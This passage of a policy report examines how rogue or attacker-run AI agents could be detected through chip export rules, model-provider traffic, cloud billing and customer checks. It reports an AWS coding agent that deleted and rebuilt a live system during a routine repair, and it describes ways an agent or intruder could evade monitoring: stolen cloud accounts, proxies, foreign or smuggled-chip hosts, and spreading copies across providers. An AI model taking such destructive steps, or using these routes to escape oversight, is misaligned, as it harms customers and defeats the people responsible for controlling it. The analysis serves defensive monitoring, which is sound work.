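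Congress could settle part of this argument by passing a law, which would be harder for a later administration to drop than the Diffusion Rule was. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring rented chips under export controls, by 369 votes to 22 (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*). In mid-November, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) predicted that this bill or a similar one would move forward. On 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it among forthcoming legislation.

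As of early December, the US has checks for large Chinese tenants and for some chip sales to China, but apparently no general rule requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers who rent a few chips.

### Traffic to the companies that run models

Observers could also look for the connection between an agent and its model. *Signals in the Noise* calls this the "single most reliable structural detection point currently available". It argues that leading models now do much of their reasoning while they work, so an agent using one has to contact the model's provider at every step, and that only a few companies run such models.

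The claim rests largely on 14 interviews Bollinger and colleagues held with people who work in AI security, model deployment, cybersecurity operations, AI safety research, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations. The interviewees had more confidence in this lead than in any other they discussed. Confidentiality probably made them more candid, but readers can't tell which of them had worked with this kind of traffic.

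The study's own ratings are more cautious. Of the 12 kinds of trace it covers, traffic to model providers is rated high for value but only medium for feasibility. Two others are rated high for both: transcripts that users publish of AI systems behaving badly, and agents doing far more than a task requires. Bollinger and colleagues also say that outsiders can monitor this provider traffic with existing open-source methods, without privileged access. That is doubtful for most operators. Public records can show where a provider's servers are, but usually only a network company, an intelligence agency or the provider can see who is connecting to them.

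Having access would not be enough either, because so many people use AI. Suppose a network company has a million customers, 200,000 of whom contact a model provider on a given day, and 20 of those are running attacks. Knowing that an attacker is among the 200,000 gives

$$\log_2\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{200{,}000} \approx 2.3 \text{ bits}$$

and leaves 10,000 customers for every attacker. The company would need some further sign to tell them apart.

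A connection to an AI provider is much more informative when it comes from a machine that has no reason to use AI. In June 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described LAMEHUG, malware that Russian state hackers had used against Ukrainian targets. Mittelsteadt and colleagues explain that it got its attack commands from a language model while it ran, instead of carrying a fixed list. An administrator who knows what a payroll server normally does would easily notice if it started contacting an AI company. This makes the traffic useful for monitoring one's own network, but the administrator would learn only which provider to contact.

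The main weakness of the claim is that an operator with ten chips can run a model the size of GLM-5 without a provider. Bollinger and colleagues accept this limit. Their claim is strongest for agents that need the most capable commercial models, and fewer agents will need those models if open-weight models become good enough for more kinds of attack.

Even commercial models don't always produce traffic that outsiders can recognise. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used models on OpenAI's own systems, so only OpenAI could see the requests. Bollinger and colleagues mention another case from December 2025, in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine repair job and decided to delete and rebuild a live system. Customers lost service for 13 hours. The agent was working where its owner had put it, and its requests to the model would have looked like any other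 coding job's.

Bollinger and colleagues published their study in June 2026 and describe its methods as exploratory. They had not tested them on a real loss of control because nobody had confirmed one at the time. They also accept that open-source methods can't detect such an event in real time or with high confidence, and that companies hold many of the most revealing records. They recommend that cloud companies share data with independent monitors, which would address this weakness better than watching traffic from outside.

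### Hijacked cloud accounts

Customer checks identify the person who opened an account, who may not be the person using it. When an intruder installs a model in another company's cloud environment, as Google suspects UNC6508 of doing, the cloud provider may have a correct name, a valid payment card and years of honest history on file that all belong to the victim. The same would be true if an agent in a rogue deployment used a stolen cloud password to get computing power for itself.

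The bill can still reveal the intruder. If an accounting firm that has never used AI chips suddenly has ten running all night, both the host and the firm have good reason to ask why. But if a company normally runs 1,000 chips, ten more add only 1% to its bill, and its staff might assume that a colleague had started them, so a sensible intruder would choose a heavy user of AI. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for unusual bills and purchases of computing power, which a cloud host could do automatically for all its customers.

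A host can also make hijacking harder by limiting how many AI chips an account may start without approval. The limit would protect the accounting firm but do little for the AI company, which needs a high limit for its normal work.

Once the host discovers the intrusion, it can look up when the new machines started, which password or key was used to start them, and where the intruder connected from. It can also preserve their disks, which may contain the model and perhaps the harness. This is more evidence than a victim of the attack usually has, and some of it could link the intruder to other cases. But the intruder may connect through a proxy, and a careful one would encrypt the disks or delete the machines afterwards.

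An intruder who uses someone else's account depends on the owner not noticing. A new account under a false name may last longer, but then the intruder has to pay for the chips.

### Foreign hosts and smuggled chips

An operator can avoid identity checks by finding a host that doesn't make them. The November rule applies to advanced US chips anywhere in the world, but it doesn't require a small foreign host to collect any information about a customer who rents ten chips. If Congress revived the 2021 plan, it would apply only to US cloud companies, so attackers could move to foreign ones. Moving a model to a new host means copying its files and changing an address in the harness, which should take a few hours.

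US authorities have some influence over foreign hosts because the hosts want more chips. Stan reports that the Commerce Department may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or blacklisting. A large data centre in Malaysia has a lot to lose from such measures. A host that already has all the chips it needs has less to lose, and one that bought smuggled chips is already hiding from the authorities.

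Patel and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be around a million chips. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's commercial model of chip production, and outsiders can't easily check it. But even if it is ten times too high, the remaining 100,000 or so chips would be enough to run 10,000 copies of a model the size of GLM-5 outside the reach of US customer checks. A state hacking group in China could use those, or chips made by Chinese companies.

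Chinese hosts may keep perfectly good records of who uses their chips but, as with DeepSeek's logs, investigators elsewhere can't expect to see them.

### Small models and ordinary customers

Some operators will need no host. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 GB and fits on a gaming graphics card. The only record outside the operator's home might be a shop receipt for the card. Small models are worse at hacking than large ones, but the Qwen model that Chocron and colleagues tested still broke into simple websites about half the time. An operator can also rent chips to run a large model for only the hard parts.

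Operators who rent chips can spread the work among several hosts, as others spread it among model providers. A single copy of a large model runs badly if its chips are in different data centres, but an operator could still place each copy with a different host. Each host would then see a customer with ten chips and a modest bill.

Regulators could lower the limit to catch such customers. A limit of ten chips would include our attacker, but also universities, hospitals and many small companies. All of them would have to hand over identity documents, which the hosts would have to store safely. Records of network destinations are even more sensitive, because they can show that a customer has contacted a clinic, a law firm or a newspaper. The idea isn't unreasonable, since banks already make similar checks, but banks can also look at their customers' transactions. A host that doesn't read its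 customers' data knows much less about what they are doing.

A host can't recognise an attack from how its chips are used. A security company testing a client's network with CyberStrikeAI and a criminal using the same tool would rent the same number of chips and keep them equally busy. The host can detect machines that scan large numbers of addresses and ask the customer for proof of permission, but it would see no scanning if the customer kept the harness on another server. Power measurements that distinguish training from running a model wouldn't show whether the customer had the target's permission.

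Hosts could get most of the benefit with less intrusion by keeping account and usage records for a fixed period and searching them only when an investigator supplies an address or a time. In the freight case, this would let the police find the man's account after they found his server, if he rented the chips in his own name or at least paid by a traceable method. It would not stop him from renting the ten chips.
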